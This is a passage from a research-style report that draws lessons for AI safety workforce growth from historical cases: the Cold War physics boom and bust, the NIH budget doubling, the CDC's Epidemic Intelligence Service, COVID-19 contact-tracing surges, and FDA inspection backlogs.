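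The military had several reasons to cut back. Its auditors doubted that basic research at universities had produced an adequate return, while students and professors protested the military's presence on campus during the Vietnam War. According to Optica, a society for optics researchers, Congress passed the Mansfield amendment in 1969, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military application, although Congress later eased the restriction. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy then led to further cuts in defense and education spending.

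*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that the Defense Department's funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. The numbers of university scientists and new doctorates declined afterward, as did the amount of research. Young scientists who had Defense Department money in 1970 were also more likely than their peers to leave universities. The comparison matters because a weak economy or disillusionment with science would have affected both groups.

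The military draft, as well as the job market, probably explains part of the 47% drop in doctorates. In the late 1960s the government stopped exempting most graduate students from service. The share of new physics graduates planning to go on to graduate school fell from 55% in 1967 to 44% in 1968, and Strassenburg thought many were looking for jobs that would keep them out of the army.

The age of a field's workers also affects how much harm is done when growth stops. H. Richard Crane, who chaired the institute's committee on physics and society, explained this in a note beside Strassenburg's article. During the 1960s, support for physics had grown by 10% to 15% a year, and new posts had absorbed a large share of new physicists. When growth stopped, retirements opened few posts because most physicists were young.

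Crane estimated that between 15,000 and 16,000 physicists with doctorates were working in the United States. If there were 15,500 and 2% retired or died each year, 310 posts would open annually. With 10% growth, employers would also create 1,550 posts, making 1,860 in all, more than enough for the 1,400 people finishing doctorates. With no growth, those 1,400 people would compete for 310 posts, so the market could collapse without anyone losing a job. The same arithmetic applies to AI safety, where most staff joined recently and few will retire soon. If funding stopped growing, most openings for newcomers would disappear.

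### Did students or politicians misjudge demand?

Economists often explain such swings with the cobweb model, in which students choose a field based on current pay but graduate years later, when pay may have changed. A single increase in demand is enough to start a cycle, unlike in the model of a dynamic shortage, where demand keeps growing.

Suppose 1,000 physicists graduate in each cohort and start at $100,000. Demand then rises, and employers will pay $130,000 if the number of graduates stays at 1,000. Every 20 additional graduates reduce starting pay by $1,000. Every $1,000 of starting pay above $100,000 attracts 10 more students to the next cohort.

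| Cohort | Starting pay when they enroll | Number who graduate | Starting pay when they graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100,000 | 1,000 | $130,000 |
| Second | $130,000 | 1,300 | $115,000 |
| Third | $115,000 | 1,150 | $122,500 |

The second cohort is too large because its members expected to earn $130,000. They earn less than that, so too few students enroll in the third cohort. Each swing is half the size of the one before, and the market eventually settles at 1,200 graduates and $120,000. If students responded twice as strongly, with 20 more enrolling for each extra $1,000, the cohorts would alternate between 1,000 and 1,600 graduates indefinitely.

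The example assumes that students don't look ahead. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen tested this kind of assumption in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004). They found that American engineering enrollments responded strongly to career prospects and that students seemed to take some account of future demand. If the students in the example correctly expected to earn $120,000, 1,200 would enroll at once and there would be no cycle.

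But students can't foresee every change. Someone who entered graduate school in 1964 could hardly have predicted the Mansfield amendment. In the example, if demand returned to its old level just as 1,200 physicists graduated, starting pay would fall to $90,000, lower than before the boom. Physics students also had to look further ahead than engineering students, who could start work after a four-year degree.

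Kaiser prefers to compare the boom to a speculative bubble. The economist Robert Shiller uses that term for a period when investors' enthusiasm, rather than a consistent estimate of value, keeps prices high. Kaiser finds three stages of Shiller's account in the history of physics: hype, amplification and feedback. The hype was the claim about Soviet graduates. Sputnik amplified it, with help from physicists and journalists. The Education Act then provided the feedback by turning the enthusiasm into fellowships and larger departments.

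The bubble comparison explains well how a number that anyone could have checked came to influence national policy. It is less convincing about the job market, because employers did hire the new physicists for most of the boom. If one large customer buys heavily for 20 years and then stops, a graph of its purchases looks much like a bubble even if every purchase made sense at the time. The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations, in which politicians exaggerated the need for physicists, the government then created real demand for them, and the surplus came when that demand fell faster than students could adjust.

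### Forecasts of scientist supply and demand

Forecasting may not be a reliable way to prevent such surpluses. In 2000, a National Research Council expert panel reviewed attempts since the 1950s to predict shortages and surpluses of scientists and engineers with doctorates. Kaiser reports that the panel concluded the models had not produced accurate forecasts.

In 1964 the economist Allan Cartter predicted that the shortage of college teachers would end in 1969, and Koch agreed that it had. Cartter could use birth records because the need for teachers depended largely on the number of students, and the high birth rates that began in 1947 implied a wave of students who would finish college from 1969 onward. Koch thought the forecast was a poor guide for physics because demand for physicists depended much more on federal research budgets, which could not be predicted from birth records.

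The National Science Foundation made a worse mistake in the 1980s, when it projected a shortage of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010 without estimating demand. That alarm and new military spending helped raise the number of physics doctorates almost to its earlier peak. The Cold War then ended, and by 2002 the number had fallen 26% from its 1990s high. After hostile hearings in Congress, the foundation closed the division that had made the projection.

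Given this record, AI safety funders have reason to distrust any precise estimate of how many researchers the field will need in five years. Forecasts may be more accurate for legally required work, such as regular testing of every new model, because the number of models and the hours per test put some limits on demand.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

A boom can also end badly without a deep funding cut. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. The budget grew by about 15% a year, similar to the fastest growth of physics in the 1960s. Harris's *Scientific booms and busts* (2014) summarizes the demographer Michael Teitelbaum's account of what followed. Laboratories took on more doctoral students and temporary researchers, and scientists submitted many more grant applications. Budgets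 then stayed flat or fell after inflation. By 2012, an applicant's chance of winning a major NIH grant was significantly lower than before the doubling began.

Suppose an agency supports 1,000 of 4,000 applicants, a success rate of 25%. Its budget then doubles, and it supports 2,000. The newly funded laboratories use part of their grants to train people, who later apply for grants of their own. Once there are 10,000 applicants, the success rate is only 20%, although the agency still supports twice as many scientists as it did before its budget doubled.

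In biomedicine, research funding also increased the number of people who would later need it. Spending on equipment or permanent staff scientists would have increased that number less than spending on trainees. Teitelbaum recommends telling prospective doctoral students more about their career prospects, which might lead fewer to enter the field. This would not have warned the physicists of 1964, but a biomedical student in 2002 could have seen that the budget doubling was due to end the next year.

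Young scientists can also lose confidence quickly when funding becomes uncertain. The American government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in research grants in early 2025. Soon afterward, *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and temporary researchers in biomedicine. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Respondents may not act on their intentions and may have misremembered their earlier views, so the number who leave could be much smaller.

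### How growth changed physics

Rapid growth also affected what physicists learned. *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Some leaders of the American Physical Society opposed splitting the journal because they didn't want the field to break into separate specialties. By 1965, when it had two sections and members could choose between them, only 45% took both. The editors divided it into four journals in 1970, the year submissions stopped growing.

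Before the war, American courses on quantum mechanics, the theory of how atoms and smaller particles behave, covered its philosophical puzzles as well as its calculations. Kaiser found that the puzzles largely disappeared from teaching soon after the war. Caltech doctoral students passed down notebooks describing their oral exams, and in the early 1950s some complained in them that they had studied the puzzles for nothing, because the examiners only asked them to solve standard problems.

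Kaiser connects this change to the growth in student numbers. Calculations are much easier to grade than essays in a class of a hundred students. Timing alone doesn't prove the connection, since military sponsors also had reasons to prefer physicists who could calculate. But the possibility matters for AI safety because the field's central problems are still in dispute. A program that expands quickly may come to favor exercises with clear answers, even if the field most needs people who can work on questions that don't have clear answers.

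Specialization probably made the surplus harder to absorb. In September 1969 the American Institute of Physics surveyed representatives of 70 companies and other organizations that supported it. Of the representatives, 93% agreed that doctoral training in physics was strong but narrow, and 82% agreed that engineers could now fill posts that had once required physicists. Crane noted the irony that the long boom had begun because physicists had proved versatile during the war.

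The boom also drew on a narrower group of people. Women's share of American bachelor's degrees in physics fell from about a sixth in the 1930s to about 4% after the war, although physicists were supposedly in very short supply.

### What the expansion gained

American universities awarded 24,000 physics doctorates between 1945 and 1975. Physicists used the new money to build large particle accelerators and quickly discovered new particles. Some of the training capacity also survived the bust. Doctorates fell 47%, from a peak of roughly 1,500 a year to about 800, which was still slightly more than at the start of the 1960s.

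Cartter had expected that few people with doctorates would be unemployed, because they would take jobs from people with fewer qualifications. Physicists who left the field took their skills with them, which is a gain for the new employer but may not justify six years of specialized training. Crane considered these moves a waste, which official unemployment figures did not capture.

Gross and colleagues provide the best evidence on the value of those skills elsewhere. Many of the young scientists who left universities after the military cuts went into industry, and some became more likely to obtain patents. But in the technologies most closely related to the lost research, innovation that drew on science appears to have declined overall. Defense patents that drew on science increased at first but fell over the long run, and fewer people with doctorates went to work for defense companies. Industry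 could use scientists the universities had already trained, but the cuts also reduced the research and the supply of new scientists that later inventions would have depended on.

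## What made the Epidemic Intelligence Service last?

Physics training shrank when the military stopped paying for it. The Epidemic Intelligence Service, an American program that trains people to investigate disease outbreaks, also began with Cold War money, but 75 years later it still recruits a new class every year. It has probably lasted mainly because its trainees, called officers, do work that health departments need even when there is no emergency.

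Alexander Langmuir, the epidemiologist who founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service, left Johns Hopkins University in 1949 for the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The young agency wanted to help states control outbreaks but had hardly any epidemiologists. Langmuir recalled in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* (1980) that a year of intensive recruiting brought in two young doctors, both interested but "totally untrained".

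### The biological threat and the doctor draft

According to *The Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Hamilton, 2006), a history by the program's director at the time, Langmuir first tried to fund a training program and failed. He then argued that the country needed epidemiologists who could detect a secret biological attack, and Congress provided the money. He seems to have believed in the threat. In a later memo, *Early publications on BW theory*, he described serving from 1947 on a top-secret committee that considered biological warfare a distinct danger to the United States. But *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive* (Kelsey, 2006), a thesis on the program's history, points out that the CDC also intended the officers to investigate ordinary outbreaks.

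That second purpose kept the program useful when interest in biological defense faded. In October 1951 Langmuir and a CDC colleague presented the new service to the American Public Health Association in a talk later published as *Biological Warfare Defense* (Langmuir and Andrews, 1952). The talk made the front page in San Francisco, but Langmuir knew of no lasting effect from it, and the government's civil defense program withered. Meanwhile, the CDC was answering states' requests for help with outbreaks of every kind, whereas the National Institutes of Health, which had investigated epidemics for half a century, had said it would take "only the interesting ones". *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, also credits both fear of biological warfare and rapid local help with winning support for the young CDC.

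The military draft solved the recruiting problem. The Korean War began in June 1950, and the government planned to draft doctors from July 1951. Doctors could meet their obligation by serving at the CDC, and Langmuir received a series of applications within one week in September 1950. He also wrote to medical schools, and the first class of 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer reported for duty in July 1951. From then on, his main difficulty was choosing among applicants.

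The draft of doctors ended in 1973, according to *Drafting Doctors*, from the immunologists' association AAI, but the service could evidently still attract doctors. By Langmuir's count, 391 physicians entered it from 1961 to 1970 and 384 from 1971 to 1980. The comparison isn't clean, because the second decade includes a few years of the draft, but recruitment should have fallen much more if the draft had been the only attraction.

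### An officer's two years

Officers start with a course of about four weeks on investigating outbreaks, analyzing health data and communicating with the public. The CDC had too few staff to teach the first class, so it borrowed professors from Johns Hopkins, who taught from real cases. Later, officers with only a year's experience led many sessions. Langmuir thought people learned more from a colleague slightly ahead of them than from a senior one, and this also saved senior staff time.

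Each officer then joins a team at the CDC or a health department. Officers state their preferences, and the program matches them with available posts. Of the 95 officers in the classes of 2024 and 2025, 53 worked at CDC sites, 41 with state, local and other partners, and one in a combined post, according to the CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026).

Langmuir modeled the supervision on teaching hospitals, where a junior doctor is responsible for a patient but senior doctors guide the treatment. Officers had to be on call for outbreaks at all times, and a state that asked for help might have an officer there the next morning. Officers could therefore do useful work within weeks of starting, although training them took closer to two years.

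Officers must take part in a field investigation, analyze public health data, and present their findings in papers and talks (So, Winquist and colleagues, 2022, *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*). They must also evaluate a surveillance system, a routine for collecting and analyzing reports of disease. These requirements give supervisors specific work to check. At the annual conference, which began in 1952, officers had ten minutes to present an investigation and another ten to answer questions. Langmuir described the questioning as "often relentlessly critical".

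He also recalled that none of the program's money was ever set aside for training. The funds came from budgets for fighting particular diseases, so officers had to do useful work while they learned. Langmuir wanted to supply epidemiologists to states and other federal agencies as well as the CDC, so a graduate who moved to a state health department was a success for the program. A security firm, by contrast, loses its investment when a trainee leaves for another employer.

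### The Cutter vaccine cases

On April 12, 1955, the first polio vaccine went on sale after a successful trial. It contained virus that the manufacturers were supposed to have killed. On April 25 the CDC learned that a baby in Chicago had developed polio nine days after an injection. An officer arrived the next morning. Another officer soon reported a second case from Napa, California, and within about two days of the first report the CDC knew of six cases.

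Cutter Laboratories in California quickly came under suspicion and withdrew its vaccine. It was harder to tell whether the other manufacturers' vaccine was also dangerous. The government suspended the whole vaccination program while it checked their factories, leaving children unprotected as the summer polio season approached.

Langmuir assigned all 43 officers to the problem, including 32 who had served for less than a year. He set up a polio surveillance unit and put an officer, Neal Nathanson, in it. Officers and state epidemiologists sent the unit details of each case, which it compiled and analyzed in daily reports for about five weeks.

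Suppose two firms each supplied vaccine for 100,000 children, and about two in 100,000 would have caught polio in those weeks anyway. Two cases among one firm's children would be unremarkable, but 30 among the other's would suggest that its vaccine was causing polio. The real work was harder because other illnesses can look like polio, so an officer could misjudge a case and distort the count.

The investigation traced the cases to two lots of Cutter vaccine, according to Kelsey, and the authorities allowed the other manufacturers' vaccine back into use. The work gave the government an answer it urgently needed and let officers practice finding cases, checking diagnoses and comparing rates without a separate exercise. Senior epidemiologists could check the results as they arrived.

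The polio surveillance that began during the emergency continued for decades, and in 1957 the Surgeon General told the CDC to build a similar system for influenza. Most accounts of the Cutter investigation come from people connected with the CDC, so they may give the officers too much credit. The government's continued use of the surveillance systems is better evidence of the program's value.

The CDC could also call on its officers when new emergencies arose. Hamilton reports that 113 officers worked in the field during the anthrax attacks of 2001, and that 102 of the 161 then in the service helped respond to SARS, a new respiratory disease, in 2003. The officers already had jobs and supervisors at the CDC, so it could reassign them without recruiting anyone.

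### What graduates went on to do

By February 2026 the program had 4,175 alumni. The CDC says about 90% of graduates continue working in public health, but it doesn't explain in its annual update how it calculated the figure.

A study by So and colleagues examined how many public health leaders came from the program. They listed everyone who had held any of five kinds of post, mostly between 2000 and 2016, and matched the names with the alumni register using software and manual checks.

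| Post | People who held it | Alumni among them |
|---|---|---|
| CDC director (1953–2016) | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Director of a CDC center | 50 | 29 (58%) |
| State epidemiologist | 175 | 61 (35%) |
| CDC adviser to a foreign training program | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| CDC epidemiologist placed in a state or city | 78 | 70 (90%) |

Counting each person once, 185 of the 353 leaders were alumni. That is a large share for such a small program, but the CDC filled most of these kinds of post itself and may have preferred people it had trained. The 185 were only about 5% of the roughly 3,500 people the program had trained by 2014. That percentage understates how many graduates reached senior posts, because the study left out professors, health commissioners and many other senior people.

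Other countries copied the program, starting with Canada in 1975. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* (Jones, Dicker and colleagues, 2017) reports that 17 of the 19 foreign programs founded with CDC help between 1980 and 2000 were still training people. This suggests the design can last outside the United States, though many of the programs had foreign money and advisers at first. The researchers, most of whom worked for the CDC, estimated that about 80% of recent graduates still worked for their national health ministries or the equivalent.

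*An evaluation of the global network of field epidemiology and laboratory training programmes* (Subramanian, Herrera and Kelly, 2013), an earlier survey of 57 programs, also found that most graduates stayed in government. Close to 70% had worked there for at least five years after training, though that figure came from only one or two countries in each region. The survey also found that about 73% of people who enrolled in the foreign programs had graduated. About 1,360 had not, but nearly as many people were still in training at the time, so attrition was probably much lower than 27%.

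The best recent evidence on retention comes from *Thirty years of an advanced field epidemiology training programme* (Brinkwirth, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed graduates of a German program founded in 1996. Of the 133 people who had finished or left the program, 126 had graduated. Of those graduates, 91 responded, and 64 of the 91 (70%) worked in the German public health service. The share among all graduates would be 51% if none of the 35 nonrespondents worked there and 79% if all of them did. The lower half of that range is more likely, because the researchers recruited partly through a mailing list for staff of the national public health institute, which runs the program.

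### Could selection explain the results?

All these programs choose people who are likely to do well anyway. The American program selected 47 of 340 applicants for its 2025 class, including 23 scientists with doctorates. Most of the others were physicians or veterinarians. In the draft years, Langmuir warned candidates that they would have little chance to practice medicine for two years and couldn't negotiate their postings in advance. Many chose the military instead, and those who remained were unusually interested in the work.

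None of these evaluations estimated how many graduates would have worked in public health without the program, so their retention rates don't show how many careers it changed. If 80 of every 100 people selected would have worked in public health anyway, and 90 do so after completing the program, the retention rate is 90% but the program has changed only ten careers. Brinkwirth and colleagues say their results don't show that training caused graduates to stay or become leaders.

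The same problem affects comparisons between graduates. Of the alumni who became state epidemiologists, 66% had trained in a state or local health department. The placement may have led them to that career, but officers who already wanted it could ask for such a placement.

A fairer test would compare the last applicants admitted with the first ones rejected, who should be similar in ability and commitment. No one has done this for epidemiology, so selection could plausibly account for most of the retention and much of the leadership. AI safety fellowships, which are often even more selective, could use the same test.

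Selection is a weaker explanation for graduates' practical skills, because even an able doctor has to learn how to trace contaminated vaccine. Langmuir's first recruits were doctors with no training in epidemiology, and German participants said that university courses hardly covered outbreak investigation. In *Evaluation of Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Programs in the Eastern Mediterranean Region*, nearly 80% of graduates said training had helped them greatly with outbreaks, and 54% said the same about publishing research. Both figures are self-reported.

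### Limits on size, supervision and jobs

The service has never been large. It selected 40 officers from 274 applicants for its July 2026 class. *Examples of applied public health through the work of the Epidemic Intelligence Service officers*, a review of officers' work between 2006 and 2015, put the usual intake at about 80 a year. The program is too small to supply the thousands of people needed to trace contacts in a pandemic, but its size may have helped it last, because a few dozen graduates a year can find jobs far more easily than 1,400 new physicists could in 1970.

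Jones and colleagues found that new programs also struggled to find enough mentors until their own graduates could take over, at least two years later. If ten mentors each supervised two trainees, and half of the graduates became mentors, there would be 20 mentors after two years and 40 after four. The American program grew much more slowly, from 218 entrants in its first decade to 461 in its second, and then stopped growing. A shortage of mentors may have limited the early classes, but money or the number of posts probably mattered more later.

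Close supervision also has drawbacks. In Germany, concerns about supervision and the demands of the work sometimes kept trainees out of larger outbreak investigations, where they could have learned a lot. Participants in the evaluation also thought the program gave trainees too little practice in making decisions and taking responsibility for them.

Training adds little lasting capacity if graduates have no suitable jobs. *The direction of restructuring of a Korea field epidemiology training program* reports that South Korea's officers could not continue in the role after their service, so the country didn't build up experienced staff. The program was also poor at identifying the most capable applicants. *Public health emergency response through field epidemiology training and rapid response teams*, a review of earlier research, found that some employers filled trainees' posts while they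 were away, and some trainees returned to lower-ranking jobs.

### The threats of 2025

The American service has lasted partly because successive governments chose to keep it, but in 2025 that support became uncertain. Early that year, officials heard that dismissals of recently hired federal staff would halve the program. After the administration spared it, a federal hiring freeze threatened the next class. Incoming officers were already arranging their assignments when the CDC learned that its parent department had not yet approved hiring them. The department eventually exempted the class from the freeze, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program*.

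In October the administration sent dismissal notices to about 1,300 CDC employees, including staff of the service, and withdrew more than half of the notices within days. Axios reported in *CDC purge hits 600 workers in key offices despite reversals* that the administration had reversed the cuts to the service and other units. The department said those employees had received incorrect notices, and an unnamed health official blamed a coding error.

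These events don't explain why classes have shrunk, since the 2024 class already had only 48 officers. They may have discouraged some applicants for 2026, when applications fell by 19%, but one year's change is weak evidence. The dismissals more clearly harmed the careers that follow such training. CBS News reported that many of the recently hired CDC staff who lost their jobs in early 2025 had just moved into full-time posts from the agency's fellowships.

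## What did emergency hiring during COVID-19 achieve?

The Epidemic Intelligence Service was far too small to manage a pandemic alone. In 2020, American states and the British government used surge staffing to find tens of thousands of people within months, many of them to trace contacts. Contact tracers phone people who have tested positive, ask whom they have recently been near, and tell those contacts to stay at home. Medicines regulators also faced an emergency, but much of their work needed specialists whom they couldn't train in time.

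### Where the target of 100,000 tracers came from

*A National Plan to Enable Comprehensive COVID-19 Case Finding and Contact Tracing* (Watson, Cicero and colleagues, April 10, 2020) estimated that the United States needed about 100,000 more contact tracers. The estimate started from the number of tracers per 100,000 people in places that were already tracing or about to start: 4 in New Zealand, about 7 in Iceland, 15 planned in Massachusetts and 81 in Wuhan, China. The United States would have 13,000 tracers at New Zealand's rate and more than 265,000 at Wuhan's.

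Applied nationwide, the Massachusetts rate of 15 contact tracers per 100,000 people gave a total of about 50,000. Watson and colleagues doubled that total because the virus had already spread widely in America and testing was still inadequate. The doubling was a judgment, and Massachusetts had only just announced its plan, so nobody knew whether its rate would be enough even there.

The $3.6 billion cost estimate was based on pay of $17 an hour. A year of full-time work at that rate costs about $35,000, or $3.5 billion for 100,000 people, which leaves almost nothing for supervisors, benefits or software.

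Tracers' workload depends on infections, not population, so no fixed number could have stayed right for long. A later method from George Washington University based its estimates on each state's cases over the previous 14 days. National Public Radio (NPR) applied it, assuming that each case had ten contacts and that tracers reached 45% of them. In December 2020, none of the states that sent NPR new staff figures had enough tracers, according to WHYY's *For overwhelmed and burnt out COVID-19 contact tracers, help is (hopefully) coming*. The Northern Mariana Islands, a Pacific territory with 13 tracers and a handful of cases, had plenty.

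### Hiring and training in the United States

NPR and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security surveyed state and territorial health departments throughout 2020. The table combines their published totals.

| Survey | Contact tracers | Change since previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 11,142 | |
| Mid-June 2020 | 37,110 | +25,968 |
| End of July 2020 | 41,122 | +4,012 |
| October 2020 | 53,116 | +11,994 |
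| December 2020 | 70,538 | +17,422 |

The totals are rough. In July, several states didn't reply and 12 left out county and local staff, according to Michigan Public (2020). WHYY's *COVID-19 contact tracing workforce barely 'inching up' as cases surge* noted that part of the October increase came from counting more states. Some tracers were volunteers or health department staff who had left other duties, so the increase overstates the net growth of the public health workforce.

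Training was short. Watson and colleagues thought a high school education was enough, and that recruits could learn the rest just before they started. They needed to know how the disease spreads, why isolation works, how to handle private information and how to talk to worried strangers. Johns Hopkins put a stand-alone course in the basics online on May 11, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported, but each health department still had to teach its own procedures and software.

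Even so, hiring did not keep up with the spread of the virus. Local health departments had entered the pandemic with over 20% less workforce capacity than they once had, and communities began to reopen before the new tracers were ready, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Why Contact Tracing Couldn't Keep Up With The U.S. COVID Outbreak* (2021). In Washington State, investigations rose from about 300 a week in October to more than 5,000 after Thanksgiving, while the national count of tracers grew by a third between the October and December surveys.

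Health departments coped by doing less. Maine concentrated on people under 18 or over 64, and Michigan moved away from formally tracing people who lived with a patient.

### How many people did tracers reach?

The most detailed American evidence comes from a team that included Epidemic Intelligence Service staff (Lash, Moonan and colleagues, 2021). *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* covers 74,185 cases in 14 places, each studied for about four weeks between June and October 2020. Tracers interviewed 59% of the infected people, but only 33% of all those infected named any contacts. Tracers then notified 71% of the named contacts.

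The last figure leaves out contacts whom nobody named. Lash and colleagues estimated that infected people would have named about 218,000 contacts if everyone had given as many names as those who gave any. Tracers notified 53,314 people, or about 24% of that number. The researchers concluded that tracing was not enough to reduce transmission in most communities. It did find infections, however, and in most of the places with test results, contacts were more likely to test positive than the general population.

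More tracers would probably have helped in some places. Health departments with more than 5,000 cases generally interviewed a smaller share of their cases than departments with fewer than 1,000. New York State had nearly 50 tracers per 100,000 people in June 2020, the most in the country and more than three times the rate Massachusetts planned. But tracers in New York City completed interviews with only about half of the people who tested positive, according to Axios' *Why coronavirus contact tracing is failing* (2020).

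*Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency*, a study of a volunteer program in New Haven, Connecticut, reports that volunteers interviewed 826 of 1,705 cases. Of the other 879, the program had no working phone number for 527. Another 201 people never answered or called back, 133 refused to take part, and only 18 cases never reached a volunteer. Hiring more callers would therefore have recovered few of the missed interviews, though better records from testing sites might have recovered many.

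Trust also mattered. Lash and colleagues found that all 40 infected people in a thinly populated area gave an interview and named contacts. The tracers there were trusted members of the community and often went door to door. The area had few cases and they were falling, so the same approach might not have worked in a city.

### England's idle call handlers

In England, by contrast, emergency staff had too little work. In May 2020 the British government signed contracts for 3,000 health professionals and 18,000 call handlers, who were to form the core of a new national service, NHS Test and Trace. The National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020) reports that on June 17 the health professionals were busy for 4% of their paid time and the call handlers for 1%.

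Infections were low that summer, and the government had placed its order with little information. It soon saw that it might have too many staff, but the contracts fixed the number of call handlers for the first three months. When more flexible terms began on August 17, it cut the number to 12,000.

Contact tracers, like firefighters, need some idle time to be ready when needed. England's test and trace service aimed to use only 50% of the time it paid staff for. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) reports that tracers and other contact center staff never reached that target between November 2020 and May 2021. The share of paid time used peaked at 49% in January, when infections were high, and fell to about 11% in February.

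An agency that hires for the caseload it expects weeks later can hardly avoid errors of this size. When cases double every two weeks and a contact tracer takes six weeks to recruit and train, the agency must hire for eight times today's workload. If a lockdown then holds cases at today's level, seven-eighths of the tracers will have nothing to do.

Having plenty of staff did not ensure good results. Government scientists had advised that an effective system must reach at least 80% of the close contacts of known cases. From late May to early November 2020, the service reached 66% of the contacts it identified. It also failed to reach 18% of the people who tested positive. If those people had as many contacts, on average, as the people it did reach, the service reached about 54% of all contacts.

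From December to April it reached between 84% and 94% each week, although its callers were still idle for more than half their paid time. Staff numbers therefore can't explain the improvement. By then nearly all local authorities were following up cases the national service found hard to reach, which may have helped.

Contacts also had to stay at home once they were reached, and surveys in 2020 suggested that between 10% and 59% of them did so as instructed. Using its own model, the service estimated that testing, tracing and isolation together reduced the number of people each infected person went on to infect by 18% to 33%. Most of the estimated reduction came from people who isolated when their symptoms began, before any tracer called, and the auditors considered the estimate uncertain.

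### Which tasks could beginners do?

The English service divided its work by difficulty, according to the National Audit Office. Call handlers read standard advice to contacts from a script and passed any problems to health professionals. These professionals interviewed people who had tested positive and judged whether a case might belong to an outbreak. If it did, a regional public health team took over, particularly for schools, prisons and care homes.

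Beginners could make the scripted calls after brief training because someone else had decided what to say. Similarly, operators at Oak Ridge had watched dials without knowing what the plant made. But investigating an outbreak in a prison took experience, and the regional teams also had to train and support the new contact tracers.

Experienced managers were scarce as well. Test and Trace used management consultants to staff its central organization quickly. In November 2020 it planned to reduce their number, but the number rose from 2,164 in December to 2,239 in April 2021, when consultants made up 45% of central staff. The service blamed skills shortages and comparatively low pay in the civil service, and uncertainty about a coming reorganization. About 900 of the consultants came from Deloitte, at an expected cost of about £1,000 a day each, according to Civil Service World's *NHS Test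 and Trace still 'heavily reliant' on consultants, NAO says*.

The government might have found more experienced staff in local authorities, which already employed people to control outbreaks. The auditors saw no evidence that it had considered using local authorities to supply the callers it needed. A government review of 15 other countries found that none had expanded tracing by outsourcing it to private firms. They had generally built on staff who already knew the work.

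### Drug reviews and postponed inspections

Regulators had to judge new vaccines and treatments quickly while the pandemic disrupted their ordinary work. The European Medicines Agency used *rolling review* for COVID-19 vaccines. Its experts examined data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Suppose a company finishes the three parts of an application after two, four and six months, and each part takes a month to review. A rolling review ends after seven months, while a review that starts once all three parts are finished ends after nine.

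Rolling review removes waiting time, but the experts still have three months' work to do. It doesn't add reviewers, so a regulator that gives one product priority may still have to take experts away from other products.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also inspects drug factories, and in March 2020 it paused all but the most critical inspections. It relied instead on company records, samples and reports from foreign regulators (Mezher, *Inspections*, 2021). European regulators were especially useful. The FDA already accepted their inspections of factories in Europe, and it began to accept their inspections elsewhere, such as in India and China, according to *Drug Safety* (2024) by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

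The FDA was borrowing the work of inspectors whom other governments had trained, which was a form of reallocation. Sampling also helped, leading the FDA to place 54 foreign factories on import alert by December 2020, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GAO Calls on FDA to Prepare to Resume Inspections of Drug Manufacturers*. But RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a GAO official told lawmakers these methods could not fully replace visiting a factory and that the FDA faced a backlog. According to the law firm's summary, GAO worried that more factories would go five years without an inspection, or never have one.

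The FDA postponed some inspections again in January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading, but had largely resumed them by March. Even so, it carried out only 1,065 inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019. The FDA had about 4,200 factories on its list in 2019. Inspecting them all in turn would take two and a half years at the 2019 pace and four years at the 2023 pace. In practice, the FDA inspects the riskiest factories first, which limits the harm.

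The FDA's lasting problem was a shortage of staff. The vacancy rate among its drug investigators rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024, according to GAO. More investigators generally left than joined, and many of those who remained were relatively inexperienced, which the FDA said limited the number of inspections it could complete. The agency attributed the departures to travel, pay, poor training, workload and difficulty balancing work with home life. Some investigators spent up to 75% of their time traveling.

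These complaints are hard to fix while the FDA has a backlog of inspections. Less travel would help it keep investigators but would mean fewer inspections in the short run. GAO reported in 2024 that the FDA had plans to improve pay and training, but none that fully addressed travel or workload. GAO had already found in 2019 that vacancies were reducing inspections, so the pandemic was not the only cause of the backlog.

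### What remained after the emergency

The American contact tracing workforce shrank almost as quickly as it had grown. In late May 2021, more than half of the 36 health departments that answered NPR's survey had fewer tracers than in December. Maryland's program manager told NPR that the work was so intense that some tracers worked part-time or left after a few months. Dozens of public health leaders also resigned or lost their jobs, some after threats to themselves or their families.

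Utah moved some of its contact tracers to testing teams and vaccine clinics. When Omicron arrived, Virginia and other states ended or cut back routine tracing. There were too many cases, and tracing works only if it is fast, as the NPR reporter Simmons-Duffin explained.

England planned to keep more of its organization by moving Test and Trace into a new permanent body, the UK Health Security Agency, by October 2021. But that June, the National Audit Office found that the service had no plan for the whole system beyond July and did not yet know how much testing and tracing capacity to keep.

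In the United States, much of the money for lasting improvement arrived after the worst shortage. Congress passed $22.4 billion for testing and tracing in December 2020, when tracers were already overwhelmed. In 2021 the Biden administration allocated $7.4 billion to hire public health workers, while many departments were reducing their tracing staff. The head of Utah's tracing program said her department was scrambling to work out how to use so much funding. She also feared the money would run out within a few years, which made it risky to create permanent posts.

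Her fear proved reasonable in March 2025, when the federal government moved to cancel about $11 billion in remaining pandemic grants, many of them to state and local health departments. A group of states sued to keep the money.

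## How did US intelligence agencies expand after 9/11?

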